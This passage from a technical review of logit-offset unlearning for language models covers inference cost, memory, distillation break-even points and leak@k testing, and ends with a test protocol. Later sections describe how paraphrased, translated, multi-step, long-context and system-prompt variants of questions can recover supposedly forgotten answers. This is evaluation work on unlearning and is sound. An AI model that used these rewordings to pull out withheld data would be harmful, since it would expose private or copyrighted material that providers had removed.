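Response time depends on whether the models run in sequence or in parallel. Liu and colleagues timed both arrangements for proxy-tuning, which uses the same formula. With a 13B target and two 7B auxiliaries run in sequence on one A100, a 512-token answer took 41.6 seconds, compared with 16.4 seconds for a tuned 13B model alone. With a 70B target on five A100s, the time rose from 55.7 to 88.2 seconds.

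These increases, 154% and 58%, are well above the 108% and 20% that the formula gives for compute, because generation time does not fall in proportion to model size. In the 13B test, each auxiliary added about 12.6 seconds, or 77% of the target's time, though it has only 54% as many parameters. A developer who runs the models in turn should therefore measure the delay instead of estimating it from 2n/N.

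Running the models in parallel removes most of the delay. In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues put each of the three models on its own processor and got about the same speed as a single tuned model on one processor. The auxiliaries finish before the larger target does, so the only extra wait comes from combining the three sets of logits.

Merchant and Levy measured this wait by generating text of a fixed length with and without the auxiliaries. The total time usually rose by less than 0.1%. It rose by 0.2% to 0.5% for targets below 20 billion parameters with the largest vocabulary, about 262,000 tokens, because a larger vocabulary means more numbers have to move between processors and a smaller target takes less time per token.

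The 0.1% figure applies to auxiliaries that have their own accelerators in the same machine as the target. It does not cover auxiliaries in another building or models that share one processor.

A provider also needs enough traffic to keep both the delay and the computing bill low. Two 1B auxiliaries need about a quarter of the processor time of an 8B target. If they occupy a whole processor beside a single copy of the target, that processor is idle three-quarters of the time and the hardware bill doubles. If four copies of the target share the pair, the provider uses five processors instead of four, which matches the 25% increase given by the formula. Merchant and Levy's test machines also ran several copies of the target, an arrangement that suits a busy service better than a small one.

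### Memory

The target and both auxiliary models have to stay loaded in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 26 GB for a 13B target and another 28 GB for two 7B auxiliaries. A 70B target needs 140 GB, and two 13B auxiliaries add 52 GB. Each model also needs memory for its own cache of the text so far, which grows with the length of the conversation.

Suriyakumar and colleagues list the minimum hardware they needed for unlearning on Llama-2-70B. An L40 has 48 GB of memory and an H200 has 141 GB.

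| Method | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| UCD | 2 L40s (96 GB) | 4 H200s (564 GB) |
| Gradient ascent | 8 H200s (1,128 GB) | 1 H200 (141 GB) |
| Gradient difference | out of memory on 8 H200s | 1 H200 (141 GB) |
| NPO | out of memory on 8 H200s | 1 H200 (141 GB) |

UCD needs about a twelfth as much memory as gradient ascent for training, but four times as much in use. A provider pays for training once per forget set but for use every hour, so for a popular service the extra memory in use soon matters more than the memory saved in training. The table also contradicts the paper's claim that no existing method could run on eight H200s, since gradient ascent did.

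The gap in processor use may be smaller in practice. The 70B target model would leave only about 1 GB for the text on a single H200, so a real service would use more than one processor for it anyway. The weights of all three UCD models come to 192 GB, which would fit on two H200s.

ULD's assistant could use much less memory than its size suggests, because it reuses the target's first eight layers unchanged. A server that already holds the target would only have to store the 20 million added parameters, which take up about 40 MB. It would still have to compute the eight layers twice, because the added parameters change the values that pass through them. Sharing the weights would also require the assistant to run on the same processor as the target, whereas *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* suggests running the two in parallel to reduce latency.

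The trigram auxiliaries in Divergence Decoding save computation but use more storage, because they store precomputed scores in one array per context. If every two-token context in MUSE's 800,000-token forget set had an array of 32,000 two-byte scores, the table could reach 51 GB. Storing only the scores that matter would make it far smaller.

### Drafting several tokens at once

A large model can score five tokens of existing text in about the time it takes to write one. Speculative decoding uses this to speed up a single model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in one pass. *Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the technique to systems that combine several models.

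The drafting model gives a token v probability q(v), and the combined system gives it probability E(v). The system keeps a drafted token with probability min(1, E(v)/q(v)). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which E(v) is greater than q(v), with probability proportional to the difference. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text the combined system writes one token at a time.

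In the Baku example, suppose the uninformed auxiliary drafts the answer, giving each city a probability of one-third. At α = 1.5, the combined system gives Baku 3.5%, Paris 70.5% and Rome 25.9%. It therefore keeps a drafted Paris every time, a drafted Rome 78% of the time and a drafted Baku 11% of the time. After a rejection it always writes Paris, because that is the only city to which the auxiliary gives a lower probability than the combined system does. The final answer is Baku 3.5% of the time, which matches the combined system's probability.

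Fu and colleagues report that drafting makes contrastive decoding, which also subtracts one model's logits from another's, 1.11 to 2.23 times as fast as it is without drafting. The gain depends on how often the system accepts the drafted tokens. If it drafts five tokens at a time and accepts each with 80% probability, each pass of the target model yields about 3.4 tokens.

Fu and colleagues did not test unlearning, and their proof that drafting need never slow a system down covers weighted averages of probabilities, not differences between logits. A provider may also already use speculative decoding for the unadjusted target, in which case the relevant comparison for its users is with that faster service.

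### One API call per token

Customers who apply the offset through someone else's API face much higher costs, because they normally need one request per token, whether they reweight log-probabilities or send a logit bias. Each request has to include the prompt and the whole answer so far. For a prompt of p tokens and an answer of m tokens, the input adds up to

p·m + m(m − 1)/2.

Generating a 200-token answer to a 500-token prompt takes 200 calls and 100,000 + 19,900 = 119,900 input tokens, while an ordinary request would send 500. The second term grows with the square of the answer's length, so a 1,000-token answer to the same prompt takes almost a million input tokens.

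Prompt caching can reduce the bill. The provider keeps its calculations for text it has recently processed and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. Only 699 of the 119,900 tokens are new, namely the prompt itself and the 199 answer tokens that the customer sends back. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input costs as much as about 12,600 ordinary tokens, which is 25 times the input price of a single request. A provider may set a minimum length for cached prompts, and 500 tokens could be too few.

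Caching does little to reduce network delay. The customer can't send a request until the previous token has been chosen, so the calls for one answer must run in sequence. If each round trip takes a tenth of a second, 200 calls add 20 seconds, on top of the provider's processing time. A limit of 500 requests a minute would allow only two and a half such answers per minute. The latency figures of under 0.1% don't apply here.

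The customer could avoid most of these calls by using the remote target as the drafting model. The customer requests the whole answer, along with the most likely alternatives at each position. The auxiliaries then score the answer in one pass, and the customer keeps the tokens before the first one that the offset would change. After replacing that token, the customer requests the rest.

If the offset changes four evenly spaced tokens of the 200, the customer makes five calls, totaling 2,900 input tokens and 600 output tokens. More frequent changes would cost more. In Liu and colleagues' proxy-tuning experiments, the offset changed the target's most likely token at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, mostly early in the answer. An unlearning offset should change far fewer on questions unrelated to the forget set.

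This only works with reweighting, and only if the API can continue an unfinished answer. Nobody appears to have measured it for unlearning.

### Distilling the offset into the target

Anyone who can train the target can avoid the running costs. Merchant and Levy freeze the combined system and use it as the teacher. The student starts as a copy of the target and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on the forget set. If S is the student's distribution and E the teacher's, the loss is

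L = τ² · KL(S_τ ‖ E_τ).

The subscript τ means that we divide the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens both distributions, so less likely tokens get more weight. At τ = 1.5, the teacher's probabilities for Baku, Paris and Rome change from 3.5%, 70.5% and 25.9% to about 8%, 61% and 31%. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients that this flattening causes.

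The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the student matches the teacher, so training has a natural end, unlike gradient ascent. For Baku at τ = 1, the loss starts at 2.9. The KL divergence is printed with the student first, so it mainly penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. This suits removing an answer, but it penalises the student less for failing to reproduce every alternative that is plausible under the teacher.

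On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget and an 8B target, most of the temperatures and learning rates that Merchant and Levy tried gave better results than any earlier method, the best of which had an aggregate score of 0.67. Their best distilled model used τ = 1.5 and ten epochs:

| | Aggregate | Memorization | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Linear offset, α = 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
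| Distilled model | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The student forgets about as much as the retrained model but loses some privacy and utility. The small loss of utility is a good result because the student learned only from forget-set text, with no separate term to protect other knowledge. The student also matched the retrained model under repeated sampling. On MUSE News, it again beat earlier methods on questions about the articles, but its results varied less smoothly with the settings, which made good settings harder to find.

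To see which layers distillation affects, Merchant and Levy also calculated the gradient of the loss for the unchanged target. It reached the whole network and was largest in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models often store facts. They conclude that distillation changes more than the final layers. The test is only suggestive, because it shows where training would start to change the weights, not what remains in them afterwards.

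Merchant and Levy describe their work as the first to connect logit steering to a single model through distillation. "Who's Harry Potter?" came close in 2023, but it trained the target only on the top token at each position, whereas their student learns from the full distribution. With top-token labels, the student would learn to answer Paris every time instead of giving Rome a 25.9% probability.

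After distillation, the provider can delete both auxiliaries, including the one that has memorised the forget set. It can also publish the altered weights, because the unlearning no longer depends on auxiliaries that a user could leave out.

All of this requires access to the weights, because training changes them. An API customer would need a fine-tuning service, in which the provider trains a private copy of the model on the customer's examples. Such services usually accept text, not probability distributions, so the customer could not use the KL loss. They could instead sample many answers from the combined system and submit them as examples. Of 1,000 sampled answers about the novelist, about 35 would name Baku, 705 Paris and 259 Rome, which conveys roughly the same information as the probabilities. Merchant and Levy did not test this approach, and it would change only the customer's copy.

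### The break-even volume

Distillation costs a large amount once, while the auxiliaries cost a small amount for every token. To find where the totals cross, let I be the number of tokens that the service will process, prompts included. The auxiliaries add 4n·I operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so distilling on a forget set of d tokens for e epochs takes 6N·e·d for the student. The two auxiliaries also have to run as part of the teacher, which adds 4n·e·d. Training the auxiliaries costs the same either way and cancels. By this count, which is the one that Merchant and Levy use, distillation takes less compute when

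4n·I > (6N + 4n)·e·d, or I > e·d · (3N/2n + 1).

For a 70B target, 1B auxiliaries, ten epochs and a forget set of one million tokens, this gives 10 million × 106, or 1.06 billion tokens. At 700 tokens per request, the service reaches that volume after about 1.5 million requests.

The formula omits the 2N operations per token needed to run the frozen target, whose logits are part of the teacher's. If the target runs again in every epoch, the threshold becomes e·d · (2N/n + 1), or 1.41 billion tokens. Since the teacher never changes, a developer could instead run it once and store its logits, which would lower the threshold to 1.09 billion tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the stored logits would take up about 256 GB.

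The same forget set and number of epochs give very different thresholds for other pairs:

| Target and auxiliaries | Added compute in use | Break-even, published formula | Break-even, frozen target run every epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B with two of 7B | 108% | 38 million tokens | 47 million tokens |
| 70B with two of 13B | 37% | 91 million tokens | 118 million tokens |
| 8B with two of 1B | 25% | 130 million tokens | 170 million tokens |
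| 70B with two of 1B | 3% | 1.06 billion tokens | 1.41 billion tokens |

The threshold falls in proportion to the size of the forget set. Forgetting 20 TOFU authors takes about 15,000 tokens, so with 1B auxiliaries and an 8B target, distillation saves compute overall after about two million tokens, or fewer than 3,000 requests. An analyst who wants a model to forget the 2008 crash, however, might process 10,000 news articles of 1,000 tokens each and then stop. With a forget set of a million tokens, those 10 million tokens are below every threshold in the table, so the offset takes less compute than distillation. Merchant and Levy also recommend the offset for this kind of one-off financial test.

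The thresholds assume that the first training run succeeds. Trying five combinations of temperature and learning rate multiplies the training compute, and therefore roughly the threshold, by five. A provider also has to test the altered model before release and needs enough memory to train the target, which for a 70B model took eight H200s even with plain gradient ascent. However, generating text one token at a time usually uses a processor less efficiently than training does, so a threshold measured in hardware hours could be lower than one measured in operations.

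Factors other than compute also affect whether to distill. A company that publishes its weights has to distill however much the model is used. A provider that needs the closest match to the retrained model may prefer to keep using the offset, because distilling lowers the aggregate score from 0.78 to 0.73.

### When requests keep arriving

Deletion requests and copyright complaints arrive over time. The pool of small models that Huang and colleagues propose works well when each customer needs only one offset, but it requires much more compute if a public service has to apply every offset to every answer. Ten separate pairs of 1B models would add 29% to the compute of a 70B target and 250% to that of an 8B target.

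In δ-Unlearning, all the trained copies can share one frozen copy, so ten requests would need 11 small models instead of 20. But each offset causes small errors on unrelated text, and these could add up. Huang and colleagues do not test several offsets at once.

Training a single pair of small models on all requests so far keeps inference compute constant as requests accumulate. With UCD and Divergence Decoding, the provider has to retrain the uninformed model as well as update the informed one, unless the uninformed model started as a public model that was never trained on the newly forgotten document and the provider has not trained it on that document since. Otherwise, the uninformed model may have learned the document, which was part of the retain set until the request arrived. If both models have learned it, their offset barely changes the large model's output on it.

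Merchant and Levy used MUSE to test larger forget sets (scaling) and successive forget sets of equal size (sustainability). They scored each method on the retain set and on the original forget set, to check that later requests did not bring back what the model had forgotten. The offset, repeated distillation and every weight-changing method except gradient difference held up well, with results within the margin of error of one another. These results do not show that frequent requests are a challenge for traditional methods, although Merchant and Levy cite them as evidence of this. The offset's advantage for frequent requests is that a provider can put it into use without changing or releasing the target again.

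A provider that distills after every unlearning request must reach the break-even volume before the next request to save compute. If a new forget set of a million tokens arrives each month, distilling it into a 70B target saves compute only when the service processes more than about a billion tokens a month. The threshold rises if the student must retrain on earlier forget sets to keep them forgotten.

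A provider can also combine the two approaches by handling new requests with offsets immediately and distilling those offsets in batches, perhaps every few months. It must remove the old offset as soon as the distilled model goes into service, because the new model already gives Baku a probability of about 3.5%, and applying the same offset again would lower that to about 0.01%.

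## Testing under repeated sampling and reworded prompts

Providers have to check that the model withholds the forgotten answers in ordinary use, whether they run the offset live or distill it. They usually test this by asking each question once with greedy decoding. For the novelist's birthplace, greedy decoding returns Paris at α = 1, 1.5 and 2, so this test can't distinguish a strength that is too low from one that is too high.

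If a sampled answer names Baku with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples names it is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| System | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 21% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| α = 1.5, same as the retrained model | 3.5% | 30% | 97% |
| α = 2 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Even the retrained model names Baku in 30% of ten-sample tests, so a developer who aimed for zero would choose α = 2 or more and over-unlearn. After 100 samples, the difference between the retrained model and the system at α = 1 nearly disappears, because both almost always name Baku.

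### How Leak@k works

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this calculation into a measure called leak@k. Each sampled answer gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals, and

leak@k = the expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k).

Drawing exactly k answers and taking the highest score gives a noisy estimate. It is better to draw a larger number n and average over every possible set of k. If answers simply leak or don't, and c of the n leak, the average is

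1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 7 of 200 answers name Baku, the estimate for k = 10 is 31%, close to the true 30%.

The scoring has to capture meaning, which ROUGE often misses. For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another, and counted a leak when the reply implied the true answer. Also scoring the replies with GPT-4o mini gave similar results. They sampled 200 replies to each of the 400 questions on 20 forgotten authors, using versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of questions whose answers leaked when sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1.

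| | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| Retrained model | 8.3 | 16.9 | 38.0 | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 29.5 | 26.1 | 57.0 | 72.5 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 30.7 | 43.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE | – | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that sets priorities between forgetting and retaining. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples from the model during training, adds the answers that leak to the forget set, and trains against them.

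Leakage rises steeply with k, and they conclude from this that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But it also rises steeply for the retrained model, which gets 62% of the questions right at least once in 128 attempts. Gradient difference and NPO leak more than the retrained model at every k. BLUR-NPO leaks less, so by the standard of the retrained model it has forgotten slightly too much, and RULE has forgotten far too much. They count a method as successful if its score is low at k = 1 and grows slowly, so they treat a score of zero as ideal, which suits a developer who only wants suppression.

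BLUR-NPO leaks slightly more than the retrained model under greedy decoding but clearly less under sampling, so comparing them on the greedy column alone would be misleading.

Averages over single samples can also mislead. NPO's leak rate barely changes between the greedy column and k = 1, but Reisizadeh and colleagues found two large shifts that nearly cancelled out. When answers were sampled, questions that NPO had answered safely under greedy decoding leaked 10.7% of the time, while questions that had leaked under greedy decoding did so only 62.4% of the time. The average rate is also not enough to calculate leak@k. Drawing 32 samples exposes 63% of the questions, but would expose practically all of them if every question leaked at NPO's average rate of 20.6%. The actual figure is lower because some questions leak often and others hardly ever.

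Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, also object to tests that use greedy decoding. They propose measures of the whole output distribution, with high-probability guarantees. To reduce leakage, they add an entropy penalty to NPO, which makes the model's answers less varied. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' test, this version leaked slightly more than plain NPO, at 24.6% for one sample and 76.4% for 128.

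### What a leak reveals

On MUSE News, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked which number would replace 666 on the bus route to the Polish town of Hel; the answer in the forgotten article is 669. The retrained model's greedy reply was a string of meaningless codes, but one of its 64 sampled replies was 669. The model may have produced the number by chance, or it may have learned it from a retained article, since the benchmark splits its news articles at random.

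Leak@k counts such a reply as a leak, although a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of the 64 replies to believe. The novelist example has the same problem: at α = 1, ten samples will probably include Baku, but Paris comes up more often and Rome about as often as Baku. For a private fact, a developer should therefore also check whether the true answer is the most frequent one. But almost any leak of a passage copied from a novel counts against the system, because the reader can recognise the passage and no retrained model would produce a long one by chance.

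Long answers can also leak after sampling produces one correct token. In another MUSE example, the forgotten answer was the price of a driving test, £45.50. Once the pound sign had been sampled, the unlearned model gave probabilities of 18% to the 4, then 64% to the 5, and 86% to the final 0. These figures come from only two leaking replies, but the rise makes sense because each correct token narrows down the rest.

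An offset from an informed and an uninformed auxiliary should resist this better than a change to the first word alone, because it acts at every token. If the model samples the 4 anyway, the informed auxiliary then gives the 5 a high probability, and the formula penalises the 5. An offset trained to start a refusal lacks this protection once the model has begun to answer.

### Logit offsets under repeated sampling

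Merchant and Levy used leak@k on TOFU to test logit offsets, which Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test. They report that the distilled version of Divergence Decoding matches the retrained model, and that the linear and rank versions "remain competitive". They show the results in a graph and give no figures in the text, and "competitive" doesn't make clear how far those two versions are from the retrained model, or whether they leak more or less than it does. The two versions' memorization scores on TOFU suggest that the linear version should be close to the retrained model and that the rank version should leak less.

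The paper's "Adversarial Prompting" section concludes that forgotten information stays hard to recover "even under repeated adversarial prompting", but the test it describes only repeats the sampling. The result is good evidence about a user who asks the same question many times, but little evidence about one who changes the question.

Suriyakumar and colleagues compared greedy decoding with top-p sampling for UCD. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws from that group. On MUSE News they got these scores:

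| | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 20.99 | 38.08 | 46.15 |
| UCD, greedy | 20.5 | 36.38 | 43.87 |
| UCD, p = 0.7 | 19.69 | 35.74 | 42.44 |
| UCD, p = 0.9 | 18.92 | 33.73 | 40.34 |

More randomness lowers all three scores a little, including the one that should stay high. The table has only one row for the retrained model, so it doesn't show whether that model's scores would drop as much under the same sampling. PrivLeak, the membership test, is 9.55% for UCD under all three settings because it uses the probabilities of existing text. The table reports average scores, not the worst of many answers, so it can't show whether the model leaks the answer to a question once in 20 attempts.

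On TOFU, Suriyakumar and colleagues found identical results under greedy and top-p decoding, and present this as a sign that UCD works with either. They explain that the results match because many of TOFU's measures come from the loss on fixed answers. Such measures would be the same under both decoding methods for any system, including one that leaked heavily when sampled.

### Temperature, top-p and the order of operations

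Sampling at a temperature τ below 1 makes the likeliest tokens even likelier. Whatever its value, τ has to divide the combined logits. Suppose a provider's software divides only the target's logits by τ and then adds the offset:

t(v)/τ + α · [a(v) − b(v)] = {t(v) + α·τ · [a(v) − b(v)]} / τ.

The effective strength is now α·τ. At α = 1.5 and τ = 0.5, it drops to 0.75, and Baku gets a probability of 47%, compared with 0.2% in the retrained model at the same temperature. Applying the temperature to the sum instead makes α = 1.5 reproduce the retrained model at every temperature in this example.

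The order matters even more for top-p. The target gives Baku 93.6%, so with p = 0.9 it keeps Baku and discards every other token. An offset added after that can't change the output, which is always Baku. Merchant and Levy correctly add the offset before truncating, as do Suriyakumar and colleagues.

Even when applied in the right order, top-p can hide a leak or exaggerate one. With p = 0.9, it keeps only Paris and Rome for the retrained model, because they have 96% of the probability between them, so that model never outputs Baku. At α = 1.2, the adjusted system gives Paris and Rome only 89%, so top-p also keeps Baku, which has 10.8%. The chance that at least one of ten samples is Baku is 68% for the adjusted system and zero for the retrained model, compared with 68% and 30% without truncation. With p = 0.5, both systems would always output Paris and look identical.

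Reisizadeh and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied temperature and p between 0 and 1. On TOFU, leakage stayed almost flat as k grew at p = 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, because so small a p usually leaves only the top token. At p = 1, leakage grew with k even at a temperature of 0.2. Likewise, in the Baku example, Baku's probability is only 0.7% at α = 1 and a temperature of 0.2, but it still appears in a set of 128 samples 57% of the time. A developer should therefore test at the settings the service uses and also at a temperature and p of 1, where truncation can't hide leaks. The second test matters more if users can choose these settings.

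### Prompts that the auxiliaries don't recognise

An offset can suppress an answer only if the auxiliary models recognize what the prompt is asking. The target is larger and may recognize a wording that the small models don't. If a reworded question weakens the small models' offset for Baku from −4 to −1 but leaves the target's own probability for Baku unchanged, Baku has a probability of 77% at α = 1.5.

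*REBEL* (2026) reports that tests with standard questions often count suppressed knowledge as removed, and that other prompts recovered supposedly forgotten answers in up to 60% of attempts on TOFU. The papers that introduced δ-Unlearning, ULD, UCD and Divergence Decoding report no tests with translated questions, multi-step questions, long contexts or hidden instructions. Conclusions about these cases therefore come from reasoning about the formula, and a developer has to test them.

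To handle reworded prompts, the informed auxiliary has to connect "Which city does she come from?" with a sentence about where the novelist was born. TOFU tests this only in part, because its truth ratio rewords the answer but not the question. Merchant and Levy's word-counting auxiliaries are an extreme example of the problem, since they worked mainly on questions close to the original text. Training the informed auxiliary on several wordings should help, as it did for ULD. Yes-or-no questions are harder. If someone asks whether the novelist was born in Baku, the offset has to lower the logit for "Yes", a word with no connection to the forget set.

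If the answer to be withheld is "Baku", a French response would contain "Bakou", and a Russian one would use Cyrillic letters. The offset has to penalize those tokens, although the informed auxiliary may have been trained only on an English biography. A model with one billion parameters may also be much worse at the language than the target. Training on translations of the forget set is an obvious remedy, at least for the languages that the service's users speak.

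**Multi-step questions.** If a user asks which sea is nearest to the novelist's birthplace, the revealing answer is the Caspian. The informed auxiliary may have learned that she was born in Baku and that Baku is on the Caspian, but still fail to combine these facts. If the target writes out its reasoning where the offset can act on it, the system can suppress "Baku" in the middle of the reply, but it can't do this if the target names the sea directly.

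Small models often accept less text than large ones. If the auxiliaries can take 4,000 tokens and the target 100,000, a developer has to cut the start of a long conversation for the auxiliaries. The removed text may include the novelist's name. If it does, and the user then asks "And where was she born?", the offset is close to zero and the probability of the withheld answer stays near the target's original 94%.

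**Hidden system prompts.** Operators often put instructions before the user's text. Suppose these tell the target to play the novelist, and a user asks, "Where were you born?" If the auxiliaries receive only the question, nothing in their input refers to her. A provider can avoid this by sending all three models the same instructions, along with any documents that a search tool has added. An API customer can do this only for text they supply, since the provider may add its own instructions. Merchant and Levy mention that they handled system prompts carefully when combining models from different families, but they don't measure the effect of a mismatch.

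The answer format can also change the test result. On WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model altered with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the material to be forgotten. In one case, the model chose the wrong option but revealed relevant information in its explanation. A model altered with NPO had an accuracy of 26%, about the same as guessing, and sampling did not change it. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it over 90% of the time. Its leak score for free text was zero only because it wrote gibberish when given no options.

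### When the user supplies the answer

A user may paste the novelist's biography into the prompt and ask for a summary. A retrained model would use the word "Baku" from the pasted text. An offset that still suppresses the word makes the system worse at using text it is given, and the usual benchmarks wouldn't reveal this.

With two auxiliaries, the graded offset should mostly avoid suppressing an answer that the prompt supplies. When Baku appears in the prompt, both small models raise its score, so the difference between their scores shrinks. Suppose the difference falls from 4 to 1 and the target, with the biography in its prompt, gives Baku a logit of 9. At α = 1.5 the adjusted logit is 7.5, and Baku keeps a probability of over 99%.

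The rank rule is riskier because it uses only the order of the differences. If Baku's difference of 1 is still the largest in the vocabulary, the rule blocks it, however high a probability the target model gives it. The summary then leaves out the birthplace or gets it wrong. ULD has a related weakness because it lacks an uninformed model to cancel the effect of the prompt. If its assistant still gives Baku a logit of 4, the target's score for Baku drops by 6 at α = 1.5 and Baku's probability falls to 67%. δ-Unlearning trains on questions without the answer in the prompt, so its training doesn't teach the small model to make an exception when the answer is there.

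A provider may want this suppression, for example to stop people from getting the rest of a copyrighted passage by supplying its first half. If so, it should make that decision explicitly and test summaries and quotations separately from continuations.

### A test protocol

The following test is for a developer who has already chosen α on separate questions. It covers ordinary rewording and persistent users. A developer who expects determined attackers also needs people to look for weaknesses that a fixed list of prompts would miss.

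1. **Set up the comparison models.** Run the untouched target, the adjusted system and, if possible, two retrained models with different random seeds. Without a retrained model, use the target's answers about similar people or events that it has never seen as a substitute.
2. **Write the prompts.** Take about 400 facts from the test half of the forget set. For each, write the original question, a paraphrase, a translation, a multi-step question, a version at the end of a long conversation and a version with the service's real system prompt. Write the same six forms for closely related facts that the system should keep. Add a separate set in which the prompt states the forgotten fact and asks the system to use it.
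3. **Draw the samples.** Use 200 answers for each original question and 50 for each other form, at the service's own settings and again at a temperature and p of 1. For the forgotten facts, that comes to 180,000 answers per model and setting. Reisizadeh and colleagues needed ten minutes to generate 80,000 short answers with a model of one billion parameters, and half an hour to score them.
4. **Score the meaning.** Use an entailment model or a language model as the judge, and check a few hundred of its verdicts by hand. For novels and articles, also record the longest run of copied words. Count gibberish separately, so that a broken system can't pass.
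5. **Report leak@1, leak@8 and leak@32 for each form of prompt.** In Reisizadeh and colleagues' results, the gap between the untouched target and the retrained model was 12 percentage points for one sample and 28 for 32 samples, the widest of any k they reported.

If this takes too much compute, it is better to use fewer samples than fewer facts. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the measurement 25 times with new random seeds, the standard deviation was between 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points. The choice of questions adds far more uncertainty, up to 2.5 points with 400 facts and 5 points with 100. Comparing the models question by question reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

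The criterion for passing depends on the system's purpose. A system that should imitate the retrained model passes if, for every form of prompt, its leak rates are about as close to those of one retrained model as the second retrained model's are. A rate that is too low also fails. With only one retrained model or a substitute, the developer has to set a margin before the test, perhaps five points in either direction. Averaging over the forms could hide a leak, because a system that passes on the original questions may still reveal the data when asked in French.

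A system that only has to suppress the material passes if it leaks no more than the reference model and still writes fluent answers. For both purposes, the system should answer questions about the related facts correctly as often as the reference model does. It should also repeat a fact stated in the prompt as often as the untouched target model does, unless the provider has decided to block that fact.

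A test that finds no leaks gives limited assurance when a single leak would do harm. If none of 200 answers to a question leaks, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 1.5%. At a rate of 1.5%, 128 requests would produce at least one leak 85% of the time. For known wordings, a developer with the combined logits can get a more precise estimate by calculating the probability of the forgotten answer directly. At α = 2, the probability of "Baku" is 0.5%, and a test of 200 samples would find no leak more than a third of the time.
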